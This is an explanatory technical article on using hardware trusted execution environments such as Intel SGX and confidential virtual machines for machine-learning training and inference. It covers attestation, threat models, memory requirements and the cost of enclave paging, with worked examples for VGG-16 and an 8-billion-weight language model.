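# Trusted execution environments for machine-learning training and inference: enclave memory limits and missing accelerator support

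## What a hardware enclave protects, and from whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware isolation to prevent even the operating system and the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Intel and AMD server processors have TEEs, as do the ARM chips in many phones. TEEs are attractive for machine learning because the data are often private and the models valuable. Inference, or running a trained neural network on new input, has been possible inside a TEE with tolerable overhead. Training, or adjusting the network's weights over many passes through a dataset, ran far more slowly there because the protected memories were small and, for a long time, no graphics processor (GPU) had protection of its own.

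### Data in use

Encryption works well for data on a disk (at rest) and data moving over a network (in transit), but it doesn't normally protect data while a program is working on it (in use). A program normally needs unencrypted data in memory to compute on it, and on a rented server, someone else's software controls that memory. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider can ordinarily read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction.

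Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data that stay encrypted throughout, but according to Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, it is still several orders of magnitude too slow for practical use on networks the size of current language models. TEEs need less computation because they let the processor work on readable data while preventing everyone else from reading them.

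The usual definition of a trusted execution environment comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms. The definition requires some level of assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view data in use, change those data, or change the code that runs on them. Unauthorized parties can include other programs on the machine, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer), the system administrators and the owner of the hardware. Because the definition covers the code as well as the data, a user has grounds to trust the result of a computation as well as its secrecy.

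An enclave is the isolated region of one program's memory that a TEE such as Intel's SGX protects. Some writers, including ANSSI, use the word for any TEE. On server processors, the enclave's contents are stored encrypted in ordinary memory chips. The processor decrypts them when it reads them, computes on the plain values inside the processor, and encrypts them again before writing them back, with a key that no software can read.

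These protections are of little use to a remote customer who cannot tell a real enclave from an imitation. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which software was loaded, which the customer can check before sending secrets.

### One session, from loading to result

Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* gives the example of a cloud service that processes confidential medical images. The cloud's operating system, which the user does not trust, first loads the service's program into protected memory. The program must not contain any secrets yet, because the operating system can read what it loads. As the pages are loaded, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. When loading ends, the processor fixes this value as the enclave's measurement, *M*, and no longer allows pages to be added this way.

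Next the user's computer has to establish that it is talking to this program and no other. It does so with a key exchange, a procedure by which two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read, plus a signature:

- The user's computer picks a secret number *A* and sends *g*<sup>*A*</sup>, where *g* is a public value.
- The enclave picks its own secret *B* and returns *g*<sup>*B*</sup>, along with a signature over *g*<sup>*A*</sup>, *g*<sup>*B*</sup> and *M*. The signing key belongs to the hardware, and a certificate from the manufacturer vouches for it.
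- The user's computer checks the certificate and the signature, and compares *M* with the hash of the program it expects. It also checks that the signature covers the *g*<sup>*A*</sup> it has just sent, which rules out an old reply.
- Both sides compute the shared key *K* = *g*<sup>*AB*</sup>. The operating system, which carried the messages, knows neither *A* nor *B* and cannot.

The operator can still load a different program, including one that leaks everything, but that program will have a different measurement, so the user's computer will not proceed.

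The user waits until this point to send the keys to the images, encrypted under *K*. The enclave decrypts the images, processes them, encrypts the results and hands them to the operating system for delivery. The code that receives and stores the uploads can stay outside the enclave because it handles only encrypted files.

Customers need to check the attestation before releasing data, because otherwise they cannot detect a missing patch or a machine with the hardware protection turned off. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) states that a set-up without this check does not count as confidential computing, even if the customer has switched on the hardware protection.

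### Three families

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached mass-market processors in 2015, protect part of a program (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022, *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified*). A developer puts the sensitive part in an enclave and leaves the rest outside, including all interaction with the operating system, which enclave code cannot call directly. The user has to trust only the processor and the code in the enclave. But splitting the program takes work, and the original version of SGX had only about a hundred megabytes of protected memory.

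ARM's TrustZone splits a whole device into two worlds. The normal world runs an ordinary system such as Linux or Android, while the secure world has its own small operating system, its own memory and a few trusted applications. On phones and similar devices, software called the secure monitor switches the processor between them. The user must trust everything in the secure world, including its operating system. This version of TrustZone also has no built-in remote attestation, although researchers have added their own schemes. ANSSI leaves TrustZone out of its account of confidential computing for this reason. Without built-in attestation, a remote party needs some extra mechanism to learn what a given phone is running.

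A confidential virtual machine protects an entire guest system from its host. AMD introduced the approach with Secure Encrypted Virtualization, now in its SEV-SNP version, and Intel followed with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and ARM with its Confidential Compute Architecture. The customer's operating system and applications run inside largely unchanged, so nobody has to split a program, and each virtual machine has its own encryption key. However, much more code has to be trusted, because the protected area includes the guest's operating system and any vulnerabilities in it. Attestation is also harder. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud offering let customers verify every step of a confidential virtual machine's start-up, partly because the provider supplies the first code that runs.

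TEEs have been shifting from SGX-style enclaves towards confidential virtual machines. ANSSI still described the enclaves as more popular in commercial use, since they had been available for a decade. In May 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium wrote that TEEs most commonly take the form of confidential virtual machines. The shift matters for machine learning because these virtual machines can work with newer GPUs with built-in protection.

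### The attacker, and what the protection leaves out

A threat model defines which attackers a design is meant to withstand. For TEEs, the main attacker is a malicious administrator, who controls the operating system and the hypervisor, can tamper with a program before it starts, and could normally read its memory while it runs. Costan and Devadas assume that all such privileged software may be hostile. Another customer on the same server is a weaker attacker, against whom ordinary virtual machines should already protect. Everyone who relies on a TEE must trust the manufacturer of the chip and its keys, and no attestation can remove that dependence. Vendors also exclude most attacks by people with physical access to the machine from their threat models.

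The most awkward gap in an enclave's protection is side channels, which are observable effects of a computation, such as its timing or power use, that reveal something about the data. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a routine in elliptic-curve cryptography that multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number. The routine goes through the number's binary digits one at a time, doubling the point for a 0, and doubling and then adding for a 1. The extra addition takes time and power, so anyone with a precise enough record of the chip's power use can read off the secret digit by digit, even though the memory is isolated. The programmer can close this particular leak by adding a dummy addition at every 0, and in general much of the defence against side channels falls to whoever writes the protected program. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*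 (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks aimed specifically at machine-learning workloads inside TEEs.

A TEE also does not prevent denial of service, because the operator can always cut the power. A hostile host can make a training run lose its progress without learning anything from it. A TEE does not fix bugs in the software it protects either, so a program that leaks data through a bug will still leak it inside an enclave.

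Within these limits, the consortium aims only to make an attack by the machine's owner not "economically or logically viable", and it notes that states and some academic laboratories may judge viability differently. ANSSI is more critical. It recommends confidential virtual machines as an additional layer that makes many attacks more difficult, but considers the technology not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It advises customers who fear their provider to find another one or use their own hardware. Both positions treat the technology as a way to make attacks harder, and neither supports the marketing claim that a rented machine becomes as safe as one's own.

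### Why anyone would train inside

During inference, the user wants to hide a question and the model's owner wants to hide the weights. Training involves more that needs protection. Duy and colleagues list the data, the resulting model and the training program, whose owners often don't own the computer. For instance, a hospital's rules may forbid its records to leave the building. A company that wants to train on them must then send its program to the hospital's machines, so it needs protection from the hospital. If the hospital rents a cloud server instead, it needs to protect its records from the cloud provider.

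The by-products of training are sensitive too. In federated learning, several data owners train on their own machines and send only their updates to a central server, so that they don't have to share the data. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) surveys attacks that work from those updates. Some only establish whether a given record was in the training set, while others reconstruct the original inputs from the gradients, the corrections that training computes for each weight. Encrypting the dataset but computing gradients in the open would therefore solve only part of the problem. If the whole computation were protected, even business rivals could pool their records to train a shared model, which the Confidential Computing Consortium gives as an example use for its most demanding level of protection.

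A model's owner treats its trained weights as intellectual property because producing them took computing time, data collection and data cleaning. A TEE stops the operator from copying the weights out of memory. It does not stop a customer from sending many queries and training an imitation on the answers, because the service must return answers to its customers.

The third motive, which is newer and has less to do with secrecy, is to prove how a model was trained. Regulators increasingly ask model providers about their training data and procedures, and a provider could lie. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) outlines what an honest record would contain: the identity and version of each dataset, the training code, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate, the type of accelerator, and the start and end times. The record would be signed and tied to the exact file that results.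 A signature alone shows only who made the claims. *Laminator* (2024) was the first framework to use a TEE to attest to such claims, by running the training in an SGX enclave that hashed the inputs and outputs.

Large language models do not fit that scheme, because their datasets are too big for protected memory and training reads them in random order from an untrusted disk. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) works around this on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It fingerprints each record when the training program reads it, then combines the fingerprints using a function whose result does not depend on their order. Without seeing the data, a verifier can compare the combined fingerprint with a reference value for the dataset the provider claims to have used. The overhead stayed below 11% for common operations.

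The measurement used in remote attestation mostly describes the software as it was at launch, so it does not reveal an attacker who breaks into the program later. Attestation identifies the software and data used but, in Bicakci's words, "does not certify that the model made a good decision", nor does it certify that the data behind the model are good. If somebody slips mislabelled examples into a training set to plant a hidden fault, an attack known as data poisoning, the enclave will still hash the set correctly, train on it correctly and sign a true statement about both. Finding the fault still requires examining the data or testing the finished model.

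## What training asks of the hardware that inference does not

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, the weights, and applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative values with zero. Inference sends an input through the chain once to produce an answer. Training also works backwards from the error in the answer to find how much each weight contributed, adjusts every weight a little, and repeats the process many thousands of times. It therefore needs more memory, arithmetic and traffic between processors than inference does, and its weights keep changing. Each of these differences made training harder to run in a TEE.

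### One training step

Call the network's input *x*<sub>0</sub> and the weights of layer *n* *W*<sub>*n*</sub>. A training step then goes as follows:

- In the forward pass, each layer in turn computes *z*<sub>*n*</sub> = *x*<sub>*n*−1</sub>*W*<sub>*n*</sub> and then *x*<sub>*n*</sub> = *σ*(*z*<sub>*n*</sub>), where *σ* is the simple function. The outputs *x*<sub>*n*</sub> are the network's activations.
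- A loss function compares the last output with the right answer and condenses the error into one number, *L*.
- The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first. At each layer it computes the gradient of the weights, *x*<sub>*n*−1</sub><sup>T</sup> · ∂*L*/∂*z*<sub>*n*</sub>, and a second gradient, ∂*L*/∂*z*<sub>*n*</sub> · *W*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>T</sup>, which it hands to the layer before.
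- The weight update changes every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

The simplest update rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight. Some rules also keep running averages for each weight, called the optimizer state. SGD with momentum keeps one average, of past gradients. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two, one of the gradient and one of its square.

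The weight gradient contains *x*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, the activations that entered the layer. If a weight multiplies an activation of 3, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the product by 0.03, so calculating the weight's effect on the error requires the activation's value. *vDNN* (Rhu, Gimelshein and colleagues, 2016) points out that every layer's inputs must therefore stay in memory until the backward pass has used them. The first layer's activations stay longest, because the forward pass produces them first and the backward pass needs them last.

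Inference has no backward pass, so the program can overwrite a layer's input once the layer has produced its output or, in a network with branches, once the last branch has read it. Inference therefore needs memory for the activations of only a layer or two at a time, whereas training needs enough for the whole network's.

### Two memory formulas

These requirements give two sums:

- Training memory = weights + gradients + optimizer state + (batch size × activations per example)
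- Inference memory = weights + a small working buffer, plus a key-value cache in language models

The batch size is the number of examples the network processes before each weight update. Larger batches often make training converge better, but the stored activations grow in proportion. Some TEE systems in the survey by Duy and colleagues used smaller batches to fit the protected memory. Smaller batches shrink only the activations, since the other three terms of the training sum depend on the number of weights.

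Another way to save memory is checkpointing, which stores only some activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) reports that the activations of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, take about 60 GB at a batch size of 32. Checkpointing reduces this to about 8 GB but adds a 33% recomputation overhead.

The key-value cache is an exception to the rule that inference can throw activations away. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each new token it needs two sets of numbers, the keys and values, from every earlier token. Programs keep these because recomputing them each time would be wasteful. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the size of the cache in bytes as

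2 × bytes per number × *H* × *K* × *L* × *T*,

where *H* is the number of values in each attention head, *K* the number of key-value heads, *L* the number of layers and *T* the number of tokens. For Llama 2 13B, a model whose weights take 26 GB, a single text of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 GB of cache, so four such texts take up more memory than the weights. The same chapter estimates that training this model might involve 2.5 terabytes of activations, even with checkpointing.

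### Worked example: VGG-16

VGG-16 is an image classifier that TEE researchers have often used as a test case. Simonyan and Zisserman introduced it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) and counted 138 million weights, which take 552 MB at 4 bytes each.

The lecture slides *CNN Architectures* (Li, Johnson and Yeung, 2018) list the size of each layer's activations. These add up to about 15.2 million numbers per image, or 61 MB, although the slides print a total of 24 million. The two largest neighbouring outputs have 3.2 million numbers each, so a buffer that holds both takes 26 MB.

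- Inference on one image needs 552 MB for the weights and 26 MB for the buffer, 578 MB in all.
- SGD with momentum stores three numbers per weight: the weight, its gradient and one running average. That makes 3 × 552 MB = 1.66 GB. At a batch size of 256, which Simonyan and Zisserman used, the activations add 256 × 61 MB, about 15.6 GB. The total is 17.3 GB.
- Adam stores four numbers per weight, a count that COS597A's *Distributed Training*, a set of course slides, also gives. That makes 4 × 552 MB = 2.21 GB, and with the same activations the total is 17.8 GB.

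Activations make up about 90% of both training totals, so the choice of optimizer hardly affects memory use at this batch size. But even with a batch of one image, training still needs 1.7 GB under SGD with momentum and 2.3 GB under Adam.

Real programs use more memory than these sums suggest. Rhu and colleagues give a figure of 28 GB for training with a batch size of 256. They count two further buffers for the gradients that pass between layers, each as large as the biggest layer output. By the same arithmetic, these take 2 × 256 × 3.2 million × 4 bytes, or 6.6 GB, which explains most of the gap. Some convolution methods also need scratch space. In *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments*, Truong, Gallagher and colleagues (2021) report that inference requires over 1 GB. The software they tested copies each convolutional layer's input into a matrix nine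 times as large to speed up the multiplication.

### Worked example: a language model with 8 billion weights

The model's 8 billion weights take 16 GB at 2 bytes each. If it has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 values each, as Llama 3 8B does, the key-value cache takes 2 × 2 × 128 × 8 × 32 = 131,072 bytes per token, or 1.07 GB for 8,192 tokens. Inference on one text of that length therefore needs about 17 GB.

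Training usually mixes two precisions. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers because GPUs multiply them faster, while the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small updates do not vanish in rounding. Rajbhandari and colleagues count the bytes per weight under Adam as follows:

- 2 for the 16-bit weight, or 16 GB for this model
- 2 for the 16-bit gradient, or 16 GB
- 4 for the 32-bit copy of the weight, or 32 GB
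- 4 for the average of the gradient, or 32 GB
- 4 for the average of its square, or 32 GB

The sum is 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for the model, which is eight times the memory that the weights need at inference. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) still uses this accounting. Adam in 32-bit numbers throughout also takes 16 bytes per weight, so mixed precision reduces the size of the activations but not this total.

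Activations take up additional memory. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives their size per layer, in bytes, as *sbh*(34 + 5*as*/*h*), where *s* is the length of the text in tokens, *b* the batch size, *h* the width of the layer and *a* the number of attention heads. For one text of 2,048 tokens, a width of 4,096 and 32 heads, this is roughly 8.4 million × (34 + 80), or 956 MB per layer and 30.6 GB for 32 layers. Software that recomputes the attention scores in the backward pass does not need to store the activations counted by the second term in the bracket, which reduces the total to about 9 GB.

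### The totals beside the protected memories

Early SGX processors reserved 128 MB for enclaves, of which programs could use about 94 MB. *Characterizing AI Model Inference Applications Running in the SGX Environment* (Jing, Bao and colleagues) gives the usable amount as 92 MB in one place and 96 MB in another. One TrustZone configuration offers about 16 MB. An NVIDIA B200, a recent GPU with built-in protection, has 183 GB of usable memory.

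| Work | Memory needed | Against 94 MB (early SGX) | Against 16 MB (TrustZone) | Against 183 GB (B200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, inference | 578 MB | 6 times | 36 times | 0.3% |
| VGG-16, SGD with momentum, batch of 256 | 17.3 GB | 184 times | 1,080 times | 9% |
| VGG-16, Adam, batch of 256 | 17.8 GB | 189 times | 1,110 times | 10% |
| 8-billion-weight model, inference, without cache | 16 GB | 170 times | 1,000 times | 9% |
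| 8-billion-weight model, Adam, before activations | 128 GB | 1,360 times | 8,000 times | 70% |

The B200 can hold the amount in the last row plus the activations for one text, which take 30.6 GB. A second text would not fit, because it would bring the total to 189 GB. Recomputing the attention scores instead of storing them makes room for about six texts.

The table also shows that inference on these networks did not fit in the small memories. Truong and colleagues found that classifying an image with VGG-16 in an SGX enclave took 84.6 seconds instead of 3.2 with 28 MB of protected memory, and 4.4 seconds instead of 0.8 with 168 MB. The overflow forces SGX into secure paging, which encrypts and checks each page of memory as it moves. But when Jing and colleagues recorded the memory accesses of three other neural networks during inference, including the widely used ResNet-50, and replayed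 them in a simulated 96 MB enclave, few pages had to be moved out of protected memory and back in.

Conversely, training a small network can fit in an enclave. A network with 100,000 weights needs 1.6 MB under Adam in 32-bit numbers, plus its activations, so it fits easily in an early SGX enclave if the batches are small. Truong and colleagues mention Chiron, which trains models in SGX enclaves, and Laminator, the attestation framework in the previous section, also ran its training in one. The claim that small TEEs suit inference but not training therefore holds for mid-sized networks, where the weights fit, or nearly fit, but the rest of the training state does not.

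On ordinary hardware, a training run can exceed the GPU's memory without slowing down severely. Rhu and colleagues trained VGG-16 at a batch size of 256 on a GPU with 12 GB, less than half of what the run required. Their software moved activations to the computer's main memory during the forward pass and fetched them back before the backward pass needed them. The run was 18% slower than their estimate for a GPU with enough memory. This worked because the order of the layers is known in advance, so the software could copy large blocks at about 12.8 GB per second while the GPU was computing. Fetching 4 KB pages on demand would have reached only 80 to 200 MB per second, by the figures they cite. SGX also moves 4 KB pages on demand, and has to encrypt them too, so an enclave that runs out of memory is limited to this slower kind of transfer.

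### Arithmetic

The forward pass takes two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes four, because it has two matrix products of the same size, one for the weight gradients and one for the gradient passed to the previous layer. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the rule that training takes six operations per weight per token and inference takes two. The rule leaves out the attention scores, which matter only for very long texts. For the model with 8 billion weights, that is 48 billion operations per token in training and 16 billion in inference. Grosse, in the lecture *Image Classification*, gives the same one-to-two ratio of forward to backward operations for image networks.

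Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per image as inference, and it repeats that arithmetic over many images. Simonyan and Zisserman ran 370,000 batches of 256 images, or about 95 million images, which took as much arithmetic as classifying about 284 million. The training took two to three weeks on four GPUs. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) estimate that an unprotected GPU runs inference at least 50 times as fast as an SGX enclave on a desktop processor. If training slowed by a similar factor, those weeks would become years. A user might accept waiting a second for an answer instead of a fiftieth of a second, but few would start a training run that takes years.

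Training also makes fuller use of a GPU's arithmetic. A processor has to fetch weights from memory before it can multiply by them, and a large batch lets it use each fetched weight for many examples. How To Scale Your Model gives a calculated minimum of 240 tokens per batch for arithmetic to take longer than fetching on one Google chip. Training batches are far larger. A language model answering one user generates one token at a time, so it spends most of its time fetching weights, and faster arithmetic helps little.

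### Communication between processors

Two servers with copies of the same model can answer different users without communicating. Inference requires traffic between processors only when the model is too large for one of them, because activations must then pass from one part of the model to the next.

Training on several processors requires them to exchange data at every step, even if the model fits on each of them. The usual method gives every GPU a copy of the model and a share of the batch. Each GPU computes gradients from its share, and all of them must then apply the same average gradient to keep the copies identical. Simonyan and Zisserman trained this way on four GPUs 3.75 times as fast as on one, with exactly the same result.

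An all-reduce sums the gradients and gives every GPU the total. In its common ring form, each of *N* GPUs cuts its gradients into *N* pieces, and the GPUs pass these around a circle. After *N* − 1 passes, each GPU has the finished sum of one piece, and another *N* − 1 passes distribute the finished pieces. Each GPU thus sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the gradients. For VGG-16 on four GPUs, that is 1.5 × 552 MB = 828 MB per step, or about 306 terabytes per GPU over 370,000 steps. For the model with 8 billion weights on eight GPUs, it is 1.75 × 16 GB = 28 GB per step. Protected GPUs also have to keep this traffic secret from the host, which adds encryption overhead wherever the link between them has no protection of its own.

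Larger models depend more on these links. By Mehta's count, training a model with 70 billion weights takes 1,120 GB of memory, not counting activations. Rajbhandari and colleagues' method divides the weights, gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs, so each of eight GPUs holds 140 GB. But each GPU must then collect the missing weights from the others before it can compute a layer, which increases traffic by half.

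### Why it matters that the weights stay fixed

A trained model uses the same weights for every request, so preparation that depends only on the weights needs to be done just once. For example, Truong and colleagues stored VGG-16's largest weight matrices in a compressed, lower-precision form, so the enclave had less to decrypt for each image. This and a scheme that processes layers in slices cut the time in the smallest enclave from 84.6 seconds to 3.5.

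Slalom makes further use of the same property. It lets an enclave send its matrix multiplications to a fast, untrusted GPU and check the answers. The enclave first picks a secret random vector *s* and computes *Ws*. When the GPU returns *y* as the product *xW*, the enclave tests whether *y* · *s* equals *x* · (*Ws*). A wrong *y* has only a small probability of passing, and repeating the test with another *s* lowers that probability further. The test takes far fewer multiplications than computing *xW*, and the enclave can store the much smaller *Ws* instead of *W*. For VGG-16, this reduces what the enclave must store for the model from 550 MB to 36 MB, which fits in early SGX, and Tramèr and Boneh measured a throughput up to 20 times that of running the whole network in the enclave.

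During training, every update changes *W* and makes the stored *Ws* useless. Recomputing it requires reading all the weights, which do not fit in the enclave. Blinding, in which Slalom hides the inputs from the GPU behind random numbers prepared in advance, has the same problem. Tramèr and Boneh note that lower precision is also harder to use because the weights change greatly in magnitude during training.

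They suggest that very large batches might be most efficient, since one preparation would then serve many examples. But by the memory formula, such batches again need too much memory for a small enclave. In their tests, checking a whole batch at once was worthwhile on processors with more memory but prohibitive within SGX's limit, and they left training as an open problem.

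## Intel SGX: the protected page cache and the cost of overflowing it

When an enclave outgrew the protected memory of first-generation SGX, secure paging took tens of thousands of processor cycles per page. Paging was a large part of why training in an enclave was slow, and it became the standard explanation, but the measurements also point to causes that more protected memory would not have removed.

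### The 128 MB region

When the machine starts, the firmware sets aside a region of ordinary memory, 128 MB by default, whose size stays the same until the next restart. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes how Intel divided it:

| Part of the region | Size |
|---|---|
| Enclave data | 96 MB |
| Counters and tags for checking the data | 24 MB |
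| Integrity tree | 1.7 MB |
| Unused gaps that simplify addressing | 6.3 MB |

The enclave page cache (EPC) holds enclave memory in 4 KB pages. Programs get slightly less than 96 MB because SGX also stores its own control structures there. *SGX-LKL* (2019), which presents a system for running Linux programs in enclaves, reports experiments with about 90 MB available.

All enclaves on a machine share the EPC. A single enclave can still be far larger than the EPC, because the operating system can keep the excess pages in ordinary memory and fetch them when the program needs them.

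### Encryption and the integrity tree

The memory encryption engine, a hardware unit between the processor's caches and the memory chips, encrypts enclave memory in 64-byte lines. It generates new random keys every time the machine starts.

Encryption hides a line's contents but does not stop somebody from changing them, so the engine also stores a 56-bit tag for each line, a kind of checksum that only the holder of the key can compute. If a line and its tag do not match, the engine discards the data and locks the memory controller, and the machine has to restart.

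An attacker who controls the memory chips could also record a line with its tag and put both back later. The old pair would still match, so this replay could undo a weight update during training without being noticed. To detect replays, the engine counts how many times the processor has written each line to memory. It uses the count both to encrypt the line and to compute the tag, so an old line and tag fail the check against the current count.

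The 96 MB of data make up 1.57 million lines, and their counters take 12 MB. That is far too much to store on the chip, so the counters have to sit in ordinary memory, where the attacker could replay them as well. The integrity tree protects these counters with further counters:

- Eight counters share a line with a tag that covers all eight.
- That tag also depends on a counter one level up, which increases whenever any of the eight changes.
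- Each level needs an eighth as many lines as the level below it. The data counters fill 196,608 lines, and the three levels above them fill 24,576, 3,072 and 384.
- The counters for the last 384 lines fit in 4 KB of memory on the chip itself, where no attacker can change them.

If none of these values are in a cache, reading one line of data takes six memory accesses: one each for the data, the tag, the counter and the three levels of the tree. Writing takes more, because the engine has to check the old values before it increases the counters and recomputes the tags. The engine keeps counters it has already checked in a small cache of its own, and it can stop climbing the tree when it finds one there. At best, a read takes two accesses.

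For a program that fits in the region, the overhead can be small. Gueron tested a Go-playing program that needed no swapping and rarely left its enclave. On ten inputs, it ran 2.2% to 14% slower than without SGX, with an average slowdown of 5.5%. The overhead depended on how often the program needed data that was not in the processor's caches and had to be fetched from memory.

### Why the region stayed small

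Protecting eight times as much memory adds one level to the tree. Protecting 16 GB would therefore take three more levels than protecting 96 MB if the on-chip part stayed the same size. The Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)* notes that the tree does not scale to large memories, because updates take longer as it grows.

*VAULT* (Taassori, Shafiee and Balasubramonian, 2018) describes two drawbacks of a larger protected region besides the three extra tree levels. Less of a larger tree fits in the caches, so counters and tags make up more of the memory traffic. The counters, tags and tree also take up a quarter of the region, and the firmware sets that space aside even if no enclave uses it. A large region would therefore waste a lot of memory on a computer that runs mostly unprotected programs.

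Taassori and colleagues simulated the alternative, a machine whose tree covers all 16 GB of memory. Their test programs ran 1.71 times as long as on an unprotected machine, and the tree and tags took about a quarter of the memory. With the usual small EPC and swapping, the programs took 5.55 times as long. For programs with a lot of data to protect, a large region would therefore have been better even with Intel's original tree.

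Intel expected enclaves to be small. Its *Performance Considerations for Intel Software Guard Extensions Applications* (2018) advised developers to put only secrets and the code that handles them in an enclave, and to keep the enclave smaller than the EPC. A training program can hardly follow this advice, because nearly everything it stores is sensitive. Intel later dropped the integrity tree from the server version of SGX, which scales to 512 GB according to *SecScale* (2024).

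### One page fault, step by step

Suppose that the EPC is full and a training program in an enclave needs a weight whose page is in ordinary memory. The operating system has to do the swapping, although SGX treats it as a possible attacker, so the hardware must prevent it from reading or altering the pages it moves. Chakrabarti, Leslie-Hurd and colleagues (2017), in *Intel® Software Guard Extensions (Intel® SGX) Architecture for Oversubscription of Secure Memory*, describe the instructions, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Regaining Lost Seconds*, give the times:

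1. The processor interrupts the program, saves its state and leaves the enclave. This takes about 10,000 cycles.
2. The operating system chooses a page to evict and marks it as blocked, using the EBLOCK instruction. Each processor core keeps its own record of where pages are, so the operating system interrupts the cores that are running the enclave to make them drop their records of this page. The hardware tracks whether they have all done so.
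3. The EWB instruction encrypts the page and writes it to ordinary memory. The page needs new encryption for this, because the engine's encryption depends on the address in the protected region. EWB also assigns the page a version number, which stays in the EPC.
4. The ELDU instruction copies the page that the program needs into the EPC, decrypts it and checks it. The page must have the same contents, address and permissions as when it left, belong to the same enclave and match the latest version number. Loading takes about 44,000 cycles.
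5. The processor re-enters the enclave, which takes another 10,000 cycles, and the program repeats the read that failed.

The whole fault takes 60,000 to 64,000 cycles, compared with about 2,000 for a page fault outside an enclave. These times include the effect of a security update to the processors. Taassori and colleagues use an earlier figure of 40,000 cycles, compared with 200 for reading data already in the EPC.

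At 3.9 GHz, 64,000 cycles take 16 microseconds. A program that waits this long for every 4 KB can load at most 250 MB per second. Liu and colleagues found that the hardware loads only one page at a time and cannot interrupt a load once it has begun, so using more processor cores does not help much.

### A 46-fold slowdown

Liu and colleagues moved a simple program that reads 1 GB of data in sequence into an enclave, and it ran about 46 times slower. They traced most of the slowdown to the limited protected memory, called the enclave page cache (EPC). The data are about ten times the size of the EPC, so nearly every new page causes a fault.

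Reading in sequence is close to the worst case, because the program does so little with each page. If a program spends *c* cycles of useful work on every page it loads, it will run slower by a factor of roughly

1 + 64,000/*c*.

A 46-fold slowdown corresponds to about 1,400 cycles of work per page, or three bytes per cycle, which is plausible for a program that only reads. A program that spends 64,000 cycles on each page would take only twice as long inside the enclave as outside. The slowdown in training therefore depends on how often pages are reloaded and how much arithmetic the program does on them each time.

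### Why training overflows a small cache

A cache helps when a program soon reuses the same data. The EPC holds about 25,000 pages, and the Linux driver evicts roughly the page that has gone unused for longest, so a page is still there if the program has touched fewer than about 25,000 others since last using it. In Jing and colleagues' recordings of inference, most returns to a page came after the program had touched fewer than 16,384 others. The main exception was the weights of fully connected layers, in which every input affects every output. The program uses each of these weights only once per pass.

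In training, the program returns to data much later, especially to the first layer's activations. For VGG-16, the image classifier from the previous section, it goes through all the weights and the later activations before it needs the first layer's activations again. Even with a batch of one image, that is around 600 MB, or 150,000 pages, so the operating system has long since evicted the first activations.

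The order of the layers saves a few page faults. The backward pass starts with the layer that the forward pass has just finished, so some of that layer's pages are still in the EPC. The next training step likewise starts with the layer where the backward pass ended. The savings are small because the EPC can hold less than 6% of the 1.7 GB that VGG-16 needs to train on one image at a time.

Training VGG-16 with a batch of 256 images takes 17.3 GB of memory, or 4.2 million pages. By a rough calculation, loading each page once per step would take 69 seconds at 3.9 GHz. The arithmetic in the same step would take at least 48 seconds on a four-core processor of that generation, which can do at most about 500 billion operations per second. The step requires about 24 trillion operations, because classifying one image takes 15.5 billion multiplications and as many additions, and training takes three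 times as many operations per image.

By this estimate, paging would more than double the time per step. Over the 370,000 steps of Simonyan and Zisserman's original run, the arithmetic would take 200 days or more on such a processor, and paging would add almost 300 days.

VGG-16 does comparatively well in this calculation because most of its layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each page of weights. Paging takes a larger share of the time in networks that do less arithmetic per page.

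### A training run in a single enclave

In *Citadel*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2021) measured such a case by training AlexNet, an early image classifier with large fully connected layers, on images of 32 × 32 pixels. They rented a server with eight virtual processors and 168 MB of EPC, and used a version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, adapted for SGX. They ran everything in one enclave, so network traffic did not affect the result.

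With batches of 8 or 16 images, the program used only slightly more memory than the EPC provided, and training took 2.9 times as long as outside the enclave. With batches of 256, it took about 17 times as long. Larger batches made training faster outside the enclave because the processor could do more work in parallel. Inside, the time per pass through the dataset fell at first, then rose steeply as the activations overflowed the EPC. The factor of 17 therefore reflects both the slowdown from paging and the speed-up that larger batches gave outside the enclave.

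Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2.9-fold slowdown at small batch sizes mainly to memory encryption. Gueron measured a slowdown of only 5.5%, but training uses memory more heavily than a Go program.

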